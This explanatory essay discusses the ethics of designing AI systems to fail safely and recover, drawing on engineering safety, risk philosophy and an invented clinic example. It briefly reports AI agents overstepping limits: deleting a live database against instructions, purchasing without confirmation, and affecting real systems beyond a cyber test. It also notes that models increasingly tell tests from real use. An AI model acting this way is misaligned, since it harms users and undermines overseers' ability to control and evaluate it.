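# The ethical obligations of AI developers to design for safe failure and recovery

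## What does it mean for an AI system to fail safely and recover?

The ethics of safe failure in AI concerns what developers owe to anyone whom a malfunction may harm. It grew out of engineering ethics. Nearly 4,000 years ago, the Code of Hammurabi prescribed death for a builder whose badly made house collapsed and killed its owner. Later engineers accepted that even careful work sometimes fails, so they fitted steam boilers with valves to release excess pressure and equipped ships with lifeboats. AI reopens the question of what builders owe because developers train most current systems on examples instead of writing out their behaviour line by line, and so can rarely tell in advance which task a system will get wrong. The central dispute is whether that ignorance excuses developers or obliges them to limit the damage beforehand.

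### Failure, safe states and recovery

*Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) applies to AI the standard vocabulary of engineers who work on critical computer systems. A fault is a cause of trouble, such as a design mistake or a broken part. It can produce an error, which is a wrong value inside the system. A failure occurs when the system departs from the behaviour that people specified or could reasonably expect.

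For moral purposes, it is more useful to define *failure* narrowly, as behaviour that the system's makers did not intend and that causes or threatens harm. A chatbot can fail in this sense without crashing, as Air Canada's did when it gave inaccurate information about bereavement fares. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) cites this case among recent failures, and also counts unauthorised actions and breaches of privacy as failures. It counts it as reliable behaviour when a system detects that it lacks support for a conclusion and hands the matter to a person.

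A system's *safe state* is the condition it should enter after a failure to keep harm as small as possible. For a train, that means standing still. A *fail-safe* design brings the system to its safe state, often by stopping it. The classic example is the dead man's handle, which a train driver has to hold for the train to run. If he falls asleep, his grip loosens and the train stops. An aircraft over the ocean can't safely stop, so its designers make it *fail-operational*, meaning that it can lose one engine and still fly on and land with the other. *Safe-by-Design in Engineering* (Van Gelder, Klaassen et al., 2021) reports that aerospace engineers duplicate every crucial system, sometimes three or four times over, so that a single fault should never cause a crash.

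*Containment* limits how far the harm from a failure can spread, as watertight compartments do in a ship's hull. *Recovery* restores the people, data and services affected by a failure, as far as possible. One way to recover is *rollback*, which means returning to an earlier saved version, as a writer does when their laptop dies and they carry on from last night's copy. Rollback is often only part of recovery. A bank can restore yesterday's records and still owe something to a customer whose rent payment bounced in the meantime.

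### Failing rarely and failing with little harm

A *robust* system fails rarely. A *resilient* system does little harm when it fails. Researchers often combine the two properties in one number:

risk ≈ probability of a failure × average severity of a failure

Pan and colleagues use a version of this formula for AI agents, as does *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026). The product can be the same for very different risks. Suppose one assistant spoils a $10 order in one task out of a hundred, while another wipes out records worth $100,000 in one task out of a million. Each costs ten cents per task on average, but only the second could ruin a small firm with a single mistake. Rabanser and colleagues therefore leave safety out of their overall reliability score and treat any decline in safety as a matter for hard limits. In their simulated customer-service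 test, the newest models broke the rules markedly less often than older ones. Most violations were mild, but severe ones still occurred in rare cases.

Making failures rarer does not make each one less harmful. An assistant that errs half as often but can still delete the only copy of a database can do just as much damage when it errs. A low enough failure rate might make the remaining failures negligible, but it is hard to show that the rate is that low. Bloomfield and Rushby note that after *n* hours of testing without a failure, and with no other knowledge of the system, the chance of another *n* hours without one is only about even. Commercial aircraft must suffer no more than about one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Showing that an aircraft meets this standard by testing alone would take around 115,000 years, or more than a century with a thousand copies running at once.

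Aircraft makers close the gap by understanding the design. If they are 95% confident that it contains no faults, *n* hours without a failure support a forecast of about 10*n* more. Nobody understands the inside of a trained model well enough to claim that confidence, so Bloomfield and Rushby reject fault avoidance as the main strategy for AI. Many AI products need far less assurance than aircraft. For a claim such as one failure in a thousand uses, testing can provide much of the evidence if the tests match real use, but developers still have to handle the one failure.

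Resilience cannot undo some harms, such as a death or the leak of a secret, so robustness matters most where a failure could cause them.

### Four practices of safe design

Engineers had methods for safe failure and recovery long before machine learning. Hansson (2006), in *Safe Design*, listed four practices that recur across many branches of engineering. Varshney (2016), in *Engineering Safety in Machine Learning*, applied a closely related list to trained systems, replacing Hansson's safety barriers with procedural safeguards.

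*Inherently safe design* removes a hazard instead of controlling it, as when a builder uses fireproof material rather than keeping flammable material cool. Varshney looked for an equivalent inside the model, in predictions that people can interpret and that rest on real causes, but this has proved difficult. *Practical Solutions for Machine Learning Safety in Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) described inherently safe AI as still far off for self-driving cars, and today's large models are hardly easier to inspect. The hazards that developers can remove from an AI product usually lie outside the model. For example, a travel assistant that can search for flights but has no access to a payment system cannot buy the wrong ticket.

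*Safety factors* add reserve strength. A bridge with a safety factor of two can bear twice the greatest load its engineers expect. Hansson stresses that the reserve covers not only heavy traffic and poor steel but also mistakes in the engineers' theory, which no calculation based on that theory can account for. An AI product can hold reserves in money or in confidence. A refund assistant may be limited to paying out $50 although the firm could absorb $500, or a program that reads medical scans may refer every case to a doctor unless its confidence is well above the required level. The confidence reserve is less reliable than the dollar cap, which holds however confident the model is. Rabanser and colleagues found that recent models' stated confidence matches their average success better than before, but on one of two test suites it had become no better at separating successes from failures.

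Hansson uses *negative feedback* to mean that a system shuts itself down when a device fails or the operator loses control. His examples include the dead man's handle on a train and the safety valve on a steam boiler. An AI system can similarly stop automatically and call a person after a set number of failed attempts, or once spending passes a limit. The dead man's handle works because it needs no judgement from a sleeping driver. The AI system's stop should not depend on the model's judgement either, so it should be in ordinary software that the model cannot change.

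*Multiple independent safety barriers* are arranged in a chain so that each still protects if the one before it fails. The Titanic's hull had sixteen compartments, four of which could flood without danger, and because of this the ship carried lifeboats for only about half the people aboard. Some 1,500 died. Hansson draws the lesson that a better early barrier never justifies a weaker late one. An AI product might combine narrow permissions, a check before each irreversible action and backups that the model cannot reach. The hardest part is making the barriers independent. Pan and colleagues cite experiments in which agents running on the same model tended to fail together, so a second copy of a model adds less protection as a reviewer than it appears to.

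### Why single failures are hard to predict

Programmers write each rule in a conventional program, so when a payroll program miscounts overtime, someone can find the faulty line. A language model instead has billions of numerical settings, called parameters, which an automatic procedure adjusts until the model's output fits a vast number of examples, without anyone writing the individual rules. Douglas, Lacey and Howard (2025) observe in *Ethical Risk for AI* that developers can control the training data and still be unable to predict the model's output.

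Chance also plays a part. Training usually starts from random parameter values and takes the examples in random order, so two models trained on the same data may agree on every test but differ on an unusual case. Most products also choose each word partly at random when they run. Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, running each task five times and switching off this random choice wherever the provider allowed it. Outcomes still varied, for reasons such as rounding and server load. For a task with success rate *p*, they scored consistency as (2*p* − 1)², which is 1 when every run ends the same way, 0.36 when four in five succeed, and 0 when half do.

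Consistency was low across all the models. Many also did worse when someone reworded an instruction without changing its meaning, though most coped well with technical faults such as a tool timing out. Overall reliability improved only a little over 24 months in which capability rose rapidly. The experiment used two sets of tasks, one with only 26 usable items, and a single software setup for each, so the size of the effect in other products is uncertain.

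In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) tested whether models make the same errors each time or different ones. They split error into a consistent part (squared bias) and a variable part (variance), mostly using at least 30 attempts per question. The variable share grew as models reasoned longer or took more actions. They liken these inconsistent failures to industrial accidents. The pattern may not hold everywhere, because the models date from 2025 and larger ones were more consistent on easy questions. Some failures are also not random. Pan and colleagues cite recent cyber evaluations in which agents went beyond the test and affected real systems, which looks more like persistence than random error.

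Test results lose their value whenever the documents, the tools or the model itself change after release. Pan and colleagues describe a maintenance assistant that retrieves an outdated procedure. The model presents it as current and a technician follows it, yet no single component seems to have broken. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) report in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that testing before release has also become less informative, because models more often distinguish a test from real use. Developers sometimes know how often a system will be wrong, for example in about two answers out of a hundred, but have no way of telling which answers those will be.

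### When a model acts

When a model only gives answers, a person decides whether to act on them and may catch a mistake. An *agent* is a model that can take actions itself through tools such as a browser, a database or a payment service. Rabanser and colleagues point out that an agent with a 90% success rate and unpredictable failures may be useful as an assistant but unacceptable when it works unattended. They mention an assistant from Replit, a maker of programming tools, that deleted a live database despite instructions forbidding it, and OpenAI's Operator, which made a purchase without the user's confirmation.

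Longer tasks give an AI system more chances to make mistakes. If each step succeeds 99% of the time and the steps are independent, a fifty-step task succeeds only about 60% of the time. Real steps are seldom independent, and a system that notices its mistakes can do better, but Bengio and colleagues still listed recovery from basic errors in longer workflows among the weaknesses of leading systems in early 2026. A good final result is also weaker evidence than it used to be that the whole task went well, since an agent may issue the right refund after opening the wrong customer's file.

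Pan and colleagues therefore treat recoverability as a separate property to measure. It covers whether people can detect, stop, reverse or contain a failure, and how long detection and repair take. But the agent industry generally lacks transparency and standard safety practices, and incidents are increasing, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026).

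### Who is responsible, and in which sense

In the case of an airline's booking assistant, one company might train the underlying model and another build the booking tool on it. Both are *developers*, the first a model developer and the second a tool maker. The airline, which deploys the assistant and sets its permissions, is the *operator*. A passenger who asks the assistant to change a flight is a *user*. If the assistant cancels a stranger's seat by mistake, the stranger is a *third party*, someone the system can harm who neither operates nor uses it. An organisation can hold several of these roles at once. Douglas and colleagues ask whether each party makes decisions about a risk, benefits from it or bears it, and the stranger in this example only bears it.

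Calling someone responsible for the lost seat can mean four things. Before launch, the developers and the airline have a *duty* to guard against wrong cancellations and to make them reversible. Afterwards, somebody is *answerable*, meaning they have to explain to the stranger what happened and why. *Blame* is moral criticism, and it is fair only if the person knew, or should have known, what they were doing and was free to act otherwise. *Liability* is a legal duty to pay for harm, which the law can impose without finding anyone blameworthy. (Douglas and colleagues also recognise a moral liability, which they tie to blame.) The assistant caused the cancellation, but that alone does not make it morally responsible, just as a storm is not morally responsible for wrecking a house.

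Someone can be responsible in one of these senses but not in the others. Sometimes a harm seems to call for blame although nobody meets the conditions for it, which philosophers call a *responsibility gap*. Even then, the airline may still have to explain the lost seat and pay for it, and the duty to make the cancellation reversible applied before anyone knew which passenger would lose a seat.

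## Why would developers owe protection against failures they cannot foresee?

People usually owe precautions only against dangers they know about, so a duty to limit the damage from failures nobody has predicted needs a justification. Engineers' short justification starts from the possibility that a safety calculation is mistaken. Philosophers have looked for a broader basis in the rules for experiments on human subjects and in theories about when one person may expose another to risk.

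### The lifeboat argument

Hansson imagines a shipbuilder with a convincing plan for an unsinkable ship. The builder's analysts calculate that the chance of sinking is tiny and that lifeboats would cost more than $1 billion for each life they could be expected to save, so the same money would save far more people elsewhere. Hansson thinks a good engineer should put the lifeboats on anyway. The calculation may be wrong, and if it is, the result may be a disaster.

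Suppose the analysts put the risk of sinking at 1 in 1,000,000. There is a 1% chance that the model behind this figure is wrong, and if it is wrong, the true risk is 1 in 100. The overall risk is then

0.99 × 0.000001 + 0.01 × 0.01 ≈ 0.0001

or about 1 in 10,000. That is a hundred times the stated risk, and nearly all of it comes from the chance that the model is wrong. The price of safety changes with it. If the lifeboats cost $2 million and would save 2,000 people in a sinking, they cost $1 billion per expected life saved at the stated risk, but only about $10 million at the corrected one. A shipping line could still argue about $10 million, but the case against lifeboats is no longer obvious.

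Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, gave the general form of this reasoning. Let X be the catastrophe and A the claim that the argument for safety is sound. A safety report can only give P(X | A), the probability of the catastrophe if the report's own reasoning is sound. The probability that matters is

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

Suppose a report puts the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion. If the report has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and the catastrophe has a one in a thousand chance of happening if it is flawed, the overall probability is just over one in a million.

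A flaw can lie in the theory, in the model that applies the theory to the case, or in the arithmetic. In 1954 the designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test expected an explosion of 4 to 8 megatons. They understood the physics, but their model left out the contribution of lithium-7, and the bomb released 15 megatons. Fallout irradiated a Japanese fishing boat and one of its crew died. Ord and colleagues also discuss a safety analysis for a particle collider at Brookhaven in the United States. The analysis put the yearly risk of destroying the Earth through one feared process at less than 2 in a billion. It needed about thirty steps, and an error rate of only 1 in 10,000 per step would give the argument about a 0.3% chance of containing a mistake. The collider had been running for five years when two researchers found a real gap in the argument that the experts had missed. Their corrected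 estimate of the risk was again very low.

When a stated risk is moderate, an error in the calculation is as likely to mean that the true risk is lower as that it is higher. When the stated risk is already close to zero, the true risk can be much higher but hardly any lower. A physicist who worked on the safety of a later collider spoke of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰, and *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) compares that figure with the far larger chance that the estimate itself is wrong.

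The correction therefore makes little difference for many AI failures. If a coding assistant spoils one task in fifty, its developer doesn't need an argument about hidden flaws to know that it will spoil more. The correction matters for claims such as "this agent will practically never delete the wrong database", where the stated risk is tiny but the loss would be large. Bloomfield and Rushby showed that testing alone can hardly support such a low figure.

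Two of the three numbers are guesses, which weakens the argument. If the model has only a 0.1% chance of being wrong, and the risk would then be 1 in 1,000, the overall risk is about 2 in a million, only double the stated figure. Hansson would add the protection without trying to refine the number, as with safety factors. Ord and colleagues would still make a rough estimate. They also recommend a second, independent argument for safety, so that the case for safety fails only if both arguments do. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) points out that the engineers who warned about the space shuttle *Challenger* had no large statistical trials to rely on either. Because doing nothing is also a choice, someone who has to decide must work with rough and disputed probabilities.

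Without a limit, the argument would seem to forbid everything, because nobody can prove that dropping a pencil will not end the world. Ord and colleagues reply that where no plausible mechanism exists, *not* dropping the pencil is just as likely to end the world, so the two possibilities cancel out. Hansson's conclusion is also modest, because he asks the shipbuilder to provide lifeboats but would still let the ship sail.

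### New technology as an experiment on the public

*Ethics in Engineering* (1983), a textbook by Martin and Schinzinger, describes engineering as a social experiment. Engineers cannot know all the effects of a product until people use it, so the public are in effect its test subjects. *Technology in Society*, a textbook chapter that takes the same view, uses the Titanic as an example. British rules required only 825 lifeboat places on a ship that could carry 3,547 people, because regulators had not foreseen ships of that size. When the ship began to sink, there was time to evacuate the 2,227 people on board, but not enough lifeboats.

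The passengers lacked a *safe exit*, which the chapter defines as a mechanism or procedure for escaping harm when a product fails. A safe exit is needed only after the other precautions have failed, so it cannot rely on them. For example, if an AI fraud detector wrongly freezes a bank customer's account and every appeal goes back to the same detector, the customer has no safe exit. The customer needs to be able to phone a person who has the authority to unfreeze the account.

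Martin and Schinzinger wanted to judge such experiments mainly by informed consent. Van de Poel (2015), in *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology*, considers this unworkable. Developers cannot find everyone whom a new technology might affect, and people who never saw the terms of service cannot have consented to them. Even if developers could find everyone, requiring their consent would give each person a veto over something that might benefit millions. And for a truly new technology, the information people need to give informed consent may not exist yet.

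Van de Poel started with four principles that ethicists use to judge medical research: do no harm, do good, respect people's autonomy and treat them justly. He read three sets of rules for research on human subjects (the Nuremberg Code, the Declaration of Helsinki and the American Common Rule) and matched each article to one or more of the principles, which covered almost every obligation in the rules. He then grouped similar obligations and asked whether each made sense outside medical research.

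Some obligations, such as the duty to monitor for harm, carried over almost unchanged. In place of each person's consent, van de Poel asks for public information, approval by a democratically legitimate body, a say in how the experiment runs and a way to withdraw from it. Medical rules also require benefits to outweigh risks, but he asks only that people can reasonably expect some social benefit, since nobody knows the balance in advance. His full list has sixteen conditions.

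| Principle | Conditions |
|---|---|
| Do no harm | (1) no other reasonable way to learn about the risks and benefits; (2) monitoring that respects privacy; (3) ability and willingness to adapt or stop; (4) containment of risks as far as reasonably possible; (5) deliberate, gradual scaling; (6) flexibility, without locking society into one technology; (7) no loss of resilience |
| Do good | (8) a reasonable expectation of social benefit; (9) a clear division of responsibilities |
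| Respect autonomy | (10) information for the people in the experiment; (11) approval by democratically legitimate bodies; (12) influence for those people over the experiment; (13) freedom to withdraw |
| Be just | (14) exclusion of vulnerable people, or extra protection or benefit for them; (15) a fair spread of hazards and benefits; (16) reversal of harm or, where that is impossible, compensation |

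*Stopping* (condition 3) requires a developer to be both able and willing to shut the system down. A developer can turn off a model that runs on its own computers, but it cannot recall the copies once it has published the model's parameters. *Containment* (4) applies only as far as is reasonable. Under the Nuremberg Code, researchers should avoid experiments that may kill or disable, but nobody can promise that a technology whose dangers are partly unknown will do neither.

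*Gradual scaling* (5) comes from the philosopher Karl Popper, who wanted social reforms to proceed by small trials. A developer that gives an agent to 500 firms before offering it to 500,000 exposes fewer people to a hidden fault and has time to learn from early failures. But small trials can miss real harm. *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* (Hansson, 2004) describes a chemical that raises the rate of lung cancer among 1,000 exposed people from 10% to 10.5%. That is five cases beyond the expected hundred, too few to distinguish from chance. An assistant that slightly raises the rate of a common misfortune, such as a missed deadline or a rejected loan application, could do a lot of damage before anyone noticed.

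Van de Poel took the condition on *resilience* (7) from the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky, who argued that efforts to prevent expected dangers can reduce people's ability to cope with surprises. A hospital that hands its scheduling to an agent and dismisses everyone who could do it by hand has become less resilient, however good the agent is. *Withdrawal* (13) also depends on having an alternative. It protects users much better than third parties, who never joined and so cannot withdraw. They depend on containment and repair. The last condition puts *reversal* before *compensation* (16), so under it a developer that could have kept a backup does not meet its duty by offering money for the lost files.

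Van de Poel treats each of these conditions as a real obligation that a stronger moral reason can override, and he accepts that experience may show that some need revision. He judges whether a technology is experimental by how much practical experience people have with it, so a familiar technology can still be experimental in some respects. Nuclear power, he notes, has more than fifty years of operation behind it but remains experimental when it comes to storing waste for up to 10,000 years. By the same reasoning, a chatbot that has answered questions for years becomes experimental again when its developer lets it move money.

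### What theories of risk say about the duty

Someone who rejects the comparison with medical research can still ask, more generally, when it is permissible to expose others to risk. Hansson examined the main types of moral theory and concluded that none answered this satisfactorily.

*Consequentialists* judge acts by their outcomes, and most use expected outcomes, in which each possible result counts in proportion to its probability. If only the actual outcome counted, an engineer who sent a heavy load over a bridge with a 50% chance of collapse would have acted rightly whenever the bridge held. On the expected-outcomes view, a region that expects 300 road deaths a year with compulsory seat belts and 400 without should make them compulsory. Likewise, a developer owes a safeguard whenever the harm it can be expected to prevent is greater than its cost. The lifeboat argument is compatible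 with this view, as it only corrects the probabilities.

Hansson has two objections to judging risks by their expected outcomes. Expected outcomes are a reliable guide when there are many similar cases, as on the roads, but a poor guide to a unique disaster. They also let a gain to one person cancel a loss to another. He imagines a gas leak in a factory. A repairman can stop it but has a 90% chance of dying. Otherwise the factory must release the gas, which gives each of 10,000 neighbours a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying. That would kill ten people on average, so sending in the repairman has the better expected outcome. Hansson thinks a rational person could still refuse to send him because it would be unfair to him. Similarly, if the owner of a small firm loses all her records, it doesn't help her that an agent has saved millions of other people a few minutes each.

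*Rights-based* theories protect her better, but it is hard to stop them from forbidding too much. If even a slight risk of harm violates her right not to be harmed, nobody may drive through her town. *A Right Against Risk Imposition and the Problem of Paralysis* examines two possible solutions. The first is that only risks above some threshold violate a right. But as the philosopher Robert Nozick observed, people who hold that stealing even a penny violates someone's rights have no principled place to put a threshold. The second is to let people infringe a right for good reason, provided they compensate the person whose right they infringe. Both run into serious practical problems. Steigleder (2012), in *Risk and Rights*, tries instead to weigh the rights of the people exposed to a risk together with the rights of those who create it.

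*Contractualists* ask whether a rule can be justified to each person separately. Requiring everyone's actual agreement is unworkable, because anyone could veto a neighbour's coal stove. Hypothetical agreement is difficult too, because reasonable people differ in how much risk they accept. More recent debate is about whether to judge the rule before or after the outcome is known. Suppose an assistant saves each of ten million users an hour a year and ruins one of them. Beforehand (*ex ante*), each user has an hour to gain and a one in ten million chance of ruin, which most people would accept. Afterwards (*ex post*), one person has been ruined, while each of the millions of others would have lost at most an hour without the assistant.

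Frick (2015), in *Contractualism and social risk*, takes the ex ante view. *On Ex Ante Contractualism* objects that this view has implications contractualists would find very hard to accept. The ex post view seems to rule out many useful activities. *The Luckless and the Doomed* addresses that problem and defends the ex post view as still viable. The choice between the two views affects whether victims are owed compensation after a failure. Endörfer argues in *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* that the ex ante view cannot explain why anyone owes compensation to the victims of a useful but risky practice. On that view, if the bargain was fair beforehand, the ruined user has merely lost a fair bet. He regards compensation as an important part of the compromise that allows society to keep such practices.

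These theories agree when protection is cheap. A backup that costs a few dollars reduces expected harm, makes it less likely that anyone's rights are violated, and gives nobody a serious ground for complaint. The theories disagree about expensive protection for a few people and about repair. As the cost of protecting a few people rises, consequentialists are the first to stop requiring it. They want developers to repair damage if doing so has good effects, such as making developers more careful. Someone who believes in rights, or who takes the ex post view, can say that the developer owes repair to the person it harmed.

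Hayenhjelm (2018), in *Risk Impositions, Genuine Losses, and Reparability as a Moral Constraint*, makes repair a condition for taking a risk. In one version of her principle, it is wrong to risk permanently destroying a whole kind of thing, presumably including a species. In the other, it is wrong to risk repairable harm on a scale that nobody could realistically repair. The second version gives developers a practical limit. If a company's staff can correct a hundred wrongly altered customer files in a day, an AI agent should not be able to alter a million before anyone checks.

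### Can anyone owe protection against the unforeseeable?

Moral philosophers generally accept that nobody has a duty to do the impossible. Hansson himself raises the resulting objection, asking how a designer who cannot predict every use and misuse of a product can be responsible for events she could not foresee.

Developers can protect against failures in general if they know that some will happen, even if they cannot predict which. A developer cannot know that its agent will mistake one customer's folder for another's on a particular day, but it can know that some failure of this kind will happen somewhere. Fire brigades similarly keep engines ready without knowing which house will burn next.

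The chance that a system will fail seriously at least once grows with the number of tasks it handles. If each task has an independent chance *p* of a serious failure, the chance of at least one in *n* tasks is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* is one in a million, a user who gives an agent 1,000 tasks faces about a 0.1% chance of a serious failure, which she can reasonably ignore. The agent's developer may handle ten million tasks a month, and the chance of a month without a serious failure is then about 1 in 22,000. Real failures are not fully independent, so these figures are rough, but a developer at this scale will still regularly see serious failures that would astonish an individual user.

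This answers the objection for kinds of failure that people have seen before, but Hansson insists that engineers can never rule out new kinds. For those, the reply is that many barriers limit the harm whatever its cause. Lifeboats help passengers whether the ship has hit an iceberg, caught fire or collided with another ship. Sweden plans to put its nuclear waste in copper canisters, surround them with clay and bury them deep in rock, so that the clay may still hold the waste if the copper fails for a reason nobody thought of. A spending limit on a purchasing agent caps the loss whether the agent misread a price, followed a forged invoice or did something no one has yet imagined.

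Even when developers cannot foresee a specific failure, they need to foresee the kinds of harm that are possible, because a safeguard against one kind may not help with another. For an agent, the list of its permissions is a good place to start. An agent that can write to a customer database can corrupt it, and a developer can prepare for that without knowing why it might happen. No such list exists for a chatbot that gives people advice, since the harm depends on what they do with the advice. The duty is therefore weaker and vaguer for advice than for action, and a developer that failed to prepare for a truly novel kind of harm may not have breached any duty.

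Another reason to tie the duty to failures and their direct effects is that nobody can owe protection against everything that follows from a product. In *The paralysis argument*, Mogensen and MacAskill (2021) observe that everyday actions have large long-term consequences that nobody can foresee. If people had to avoid causing any harm through such consequences, they argue, everyone would have to do as little as possible, which is absurd. A duty to back up the data that an agent can delete does not require developers to prevent every long-term harm.

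### Cost and delayed benefits

A precaution may be possible but too burdensome, because it takes money and engineers' time and may delay a product that people need. Van de Poel allows for this by asking for containment only as far as is reasonably possible, but he does not say how to judge what is reasonable.

In simple cases, comparing expected costs is enough to decide whether a safeguard is worthwhile. Suppose a small firm's agent has a 1% chance each year of destroying records worth $100,000, so the expected loss is $1,000 a year. A daily backup at $200 a year is well worth having, while a duplicate computer system at $50,000 a year is not. The 1% estimate should already allow for the developer's own mistakes, for the reason given in the lifeboat argument.

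Delay is harder to judge, because it can also lead to deaths. Imagine a diagnostic tool that would save ten lives a month in full use. Its developer thinks there is a 5% chance of a hidden fault that would kill 200 people before anyone noticed it, or 20 if only a tenth of hospitals had the tool. Releasing it to a tenth of hospitals first reduces the expected deaths from the fault from ten to one, but the tool saves nine fewer lives for every month that the other hospitals wait. The limited release is therefore worthwhile if two weeks are enough to find the fault, but not if it takes three months, because the delay would then lead to more deaths than the limited release is expected to prevent.

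The objection from delay can therefore be correct, and the slower release is not always the more ethical choice. The objection is much less persuasive for most commercial products, since users lose very little if a shopping assistant arrives a month late. The calculation for the hospitals also treats lives as interchangeable, which a family would hardly accept if their relative died because of a fault the developer suspected. The developer has a better answer for that family if patients at the first hospitals know about the trial and can ask for an ordinary diagnosis.

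A reasonable limit on the duty would be that a developer owes a protective measure unless its total burden, including lost benefits, clearly outweighs the harm it can be expected to prevent. For irreparable harm, the developer should accept a much greater burden, because the estimate may be wrong and the mistake could not be corrected. If no practical measure exists for such harm, the developer should give the system less power or keep it out of that use. Possible disasters without a plausible mechanism would create no duty. *Big Bang, Low Bar* discusses the worry that, once tiny probabilities count, a sufficiently huge claimed disaster could block almost any activity. It argues that this worry is irrelevant to advanced AI because the probabilities people claim there are far from tiny.

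Compliance with existing rules does not settle the matter. The Titanic carried more lifeboat places than the law required.

### Do safety measures make failure worse?

If some failure is certain to come, safety measures might do harm by postponing it. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne, in *AI Safety* (2024), begin with a rock climber who is sure to fall. Four feet above the ground she asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk will not prevent her fall, but it will let her climb higher first, so a friend should refuse it and let her break an ankle now. The argument about AI has four premises:

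1. A serious failure is certain to occur. (They have in mind an event that directly kills at least 10,000 people.)
2. The more powerful we expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse we expect the result to be.
3. We should expect AI to be more powerful at its first failure if we adopt safety measures than if we do not.
4. If we expect an action to make things worse, we should not do it.

Cappelen and colleagues present the conclusion that we should not adopt the safety measures as a puzzle for their opponents to solve. They exempt ordinary precautions such as sterilising surgical instruments, because sterilising the instruments does not make them more dangerous later.

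Cappelen and colleagues consider three kinds of reply. *Optimists* reject the first premise because they expect safety to improve faster than the danger grows. Cappelen and colleagues answer that every safety measure depends on fallible people and devices, and that near-perfect control is far harder to achieve than destruction. They add that even if safety kept pace with the danger on average, one bad moment would be enough for destruction.

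*Holists* look beyond the first failure. Some hope that people will learn from it, and others that the benefits of AI will outweigh the disaster. A third group points out that the size of the first disaster is a poor guide to the total harm. If a terrorist is certain to bomb a town and a city, we should still stop him from bombing a village beforehand, even though the first attack will then be larger. Cappelen and colleagues accept this conclusion about the village but doubt that an AI catastrophe is equally certain. On learning, they say that if the argument holds for one climb, it also holds for every later climb.

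*Mitigators* reject the second premise. They would put a net under the climber, and this is the reply that matters for containment and recovery. Suppose safety measures let a system's power to do damage grow by a factor *g* before it first fails, while containment lets through only a share *r* of the damage. The failure then does less harm than it would have done without any measures if *g* × *r* is below 1. If *g* is 10, the harm halves when containment stops 95% of the damage but doubles when it stops only 80%. Chalk does nothing to cushion a fall, so with chalk alone any extra height makes the fall worse.

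Cappelen and colleagues doubt that *r* can stay small as AI becomes more powerful. They compare recovery to smoothing out the ripples after a rock has hit a pond, and note that nobody can bring back the dead. Their doubt is serious for catastrophes on the scale they have in mind, since a sufficiently powerful system might overwhelm whatever was meant to contain it. It has much less force for a refund assistant with a $50 limit that it cannot change, because the assistant could become far more capable and still lose no more than $50 on any one refund.

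They also suggest that mitigation could make matters worse by changing when failures happen. It might delay them until systems are more powerful, or spread them out over time, which raises the average damage if damage grows at an increasing rate. For example, if damage equals the square of the year in which a system fails, a failure in year 10 causes 100 units of damage, while an even chance of failure in year 5 or year 15 causes an average of (25 + 225) ÷ 2 = 125 units. This objection applies only if mitigation shifts the timing, and there is no obvious reason why keeping a backup should change when an agent deletes a file.

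However, people's behaviour could provide a reason. Hansson reports that drivers with better brakes have sometimes driven faster or braked later. The captain of the Titanic, confident in his ship, sailed at full speed at night through waters with icebergs. A company with excellent backups may dismiss its agent's small failures and give it more to do, until it makes a mistake that the backups do not cover.

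Cappelen and colleagues allow for a middle case. Handles fixed to the rock would help the climber go higher, but she could also grab them as she fell, so they might be a good idea overall. Many measures in AI products are of this kind. Others, such as narrow permissions or a limit on how many records an agent can change in an hour, give the system less power to begin with. The third premise is false of these measures because they keep the climber closer to the ground. It is also false when a developer responds to a contained failure by withdrawing the permission that caused it, so the argument does not automatically apply again to each new climb. The danger Cappelen and colleagues describe arises when a developer uses better protection to justify giving the system more power. Before letting an agent work on ten databases instead of one, the developer needs to check that its staff could restore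 all ten.

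## Do users, operators and third parties have equal claims?

The arguments for protecting people against unforeseen failures apply to users, operators and third parties alike. Yet a company that chose an AI system and profits from it seems to have a weaker claim on the developer than a stranger who has never heard of the system. The strength of a person's claim depends on whether they consented to the risk, share in the benefit, control the system, and can leave it.

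### A clinic's cancelled appointments

In an invented example, a clinic gives patients with a chronic bowel disease an infusion every eight weeks. It buys a scheduling agent from a developer and lets the agent read the calendar, cancel appointments and write to patients. The clinic is the operator, its receptionist is the user, and a patient is a third party.

One Friday evening a doctor enters a last-minute holiday for the coming week. The agent should move her patients to a colleague, but it cancels all 40 of their appointments and offers the slots to people on the waiting list. By the time the receptionist opens the calendar on Monday, 25 people have accepted. Giving those slots back to the original patients would mean cancelling on the people who took them. One of the original 40 patients waits three more weeks for her infusion, and her symptoms return.

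### Consent, benefit, control and exit

*Consent* weakens a claim because adults may decide which risks to take. The clinic's manager compared several products, signed a contract and accepted that the agent would sometimes make mistakes. The receptionist clicked "accept" when she first logged in, because her employer had told her to use the agent. The patient agreed to the infusions, but nobody asked her about the agent. Even the manager's consent has limits, since he expected an occasional double booking, not the loss of a week's treatments.

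People who benefit from a risky system can fairly bear some of its risk. The clinic saves perhaps $3,000 a month in wages, and the receptionist spends less time on the phone. The patient may get her appointments a little sooner, but she never asked for the system. Nozick argued that you can't give someone a book and then take their money to pay for it. Likewise, a small convenience the patient didn't request gives the developer little reason to expect her to accept a missed treatment.

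*Control* matters because someone who could easily have prevented a failure has less reason to complain about it. The clinic could have required a person to approve every cancellation, if the product had such a setting. If the developer offered only a choice between full access and none, the clinic had much less control than its role suggests. The patient had no control. The receptionist can correct the calendar but can't change the agent's permissions, and she was at home when it cancelled the appointments.

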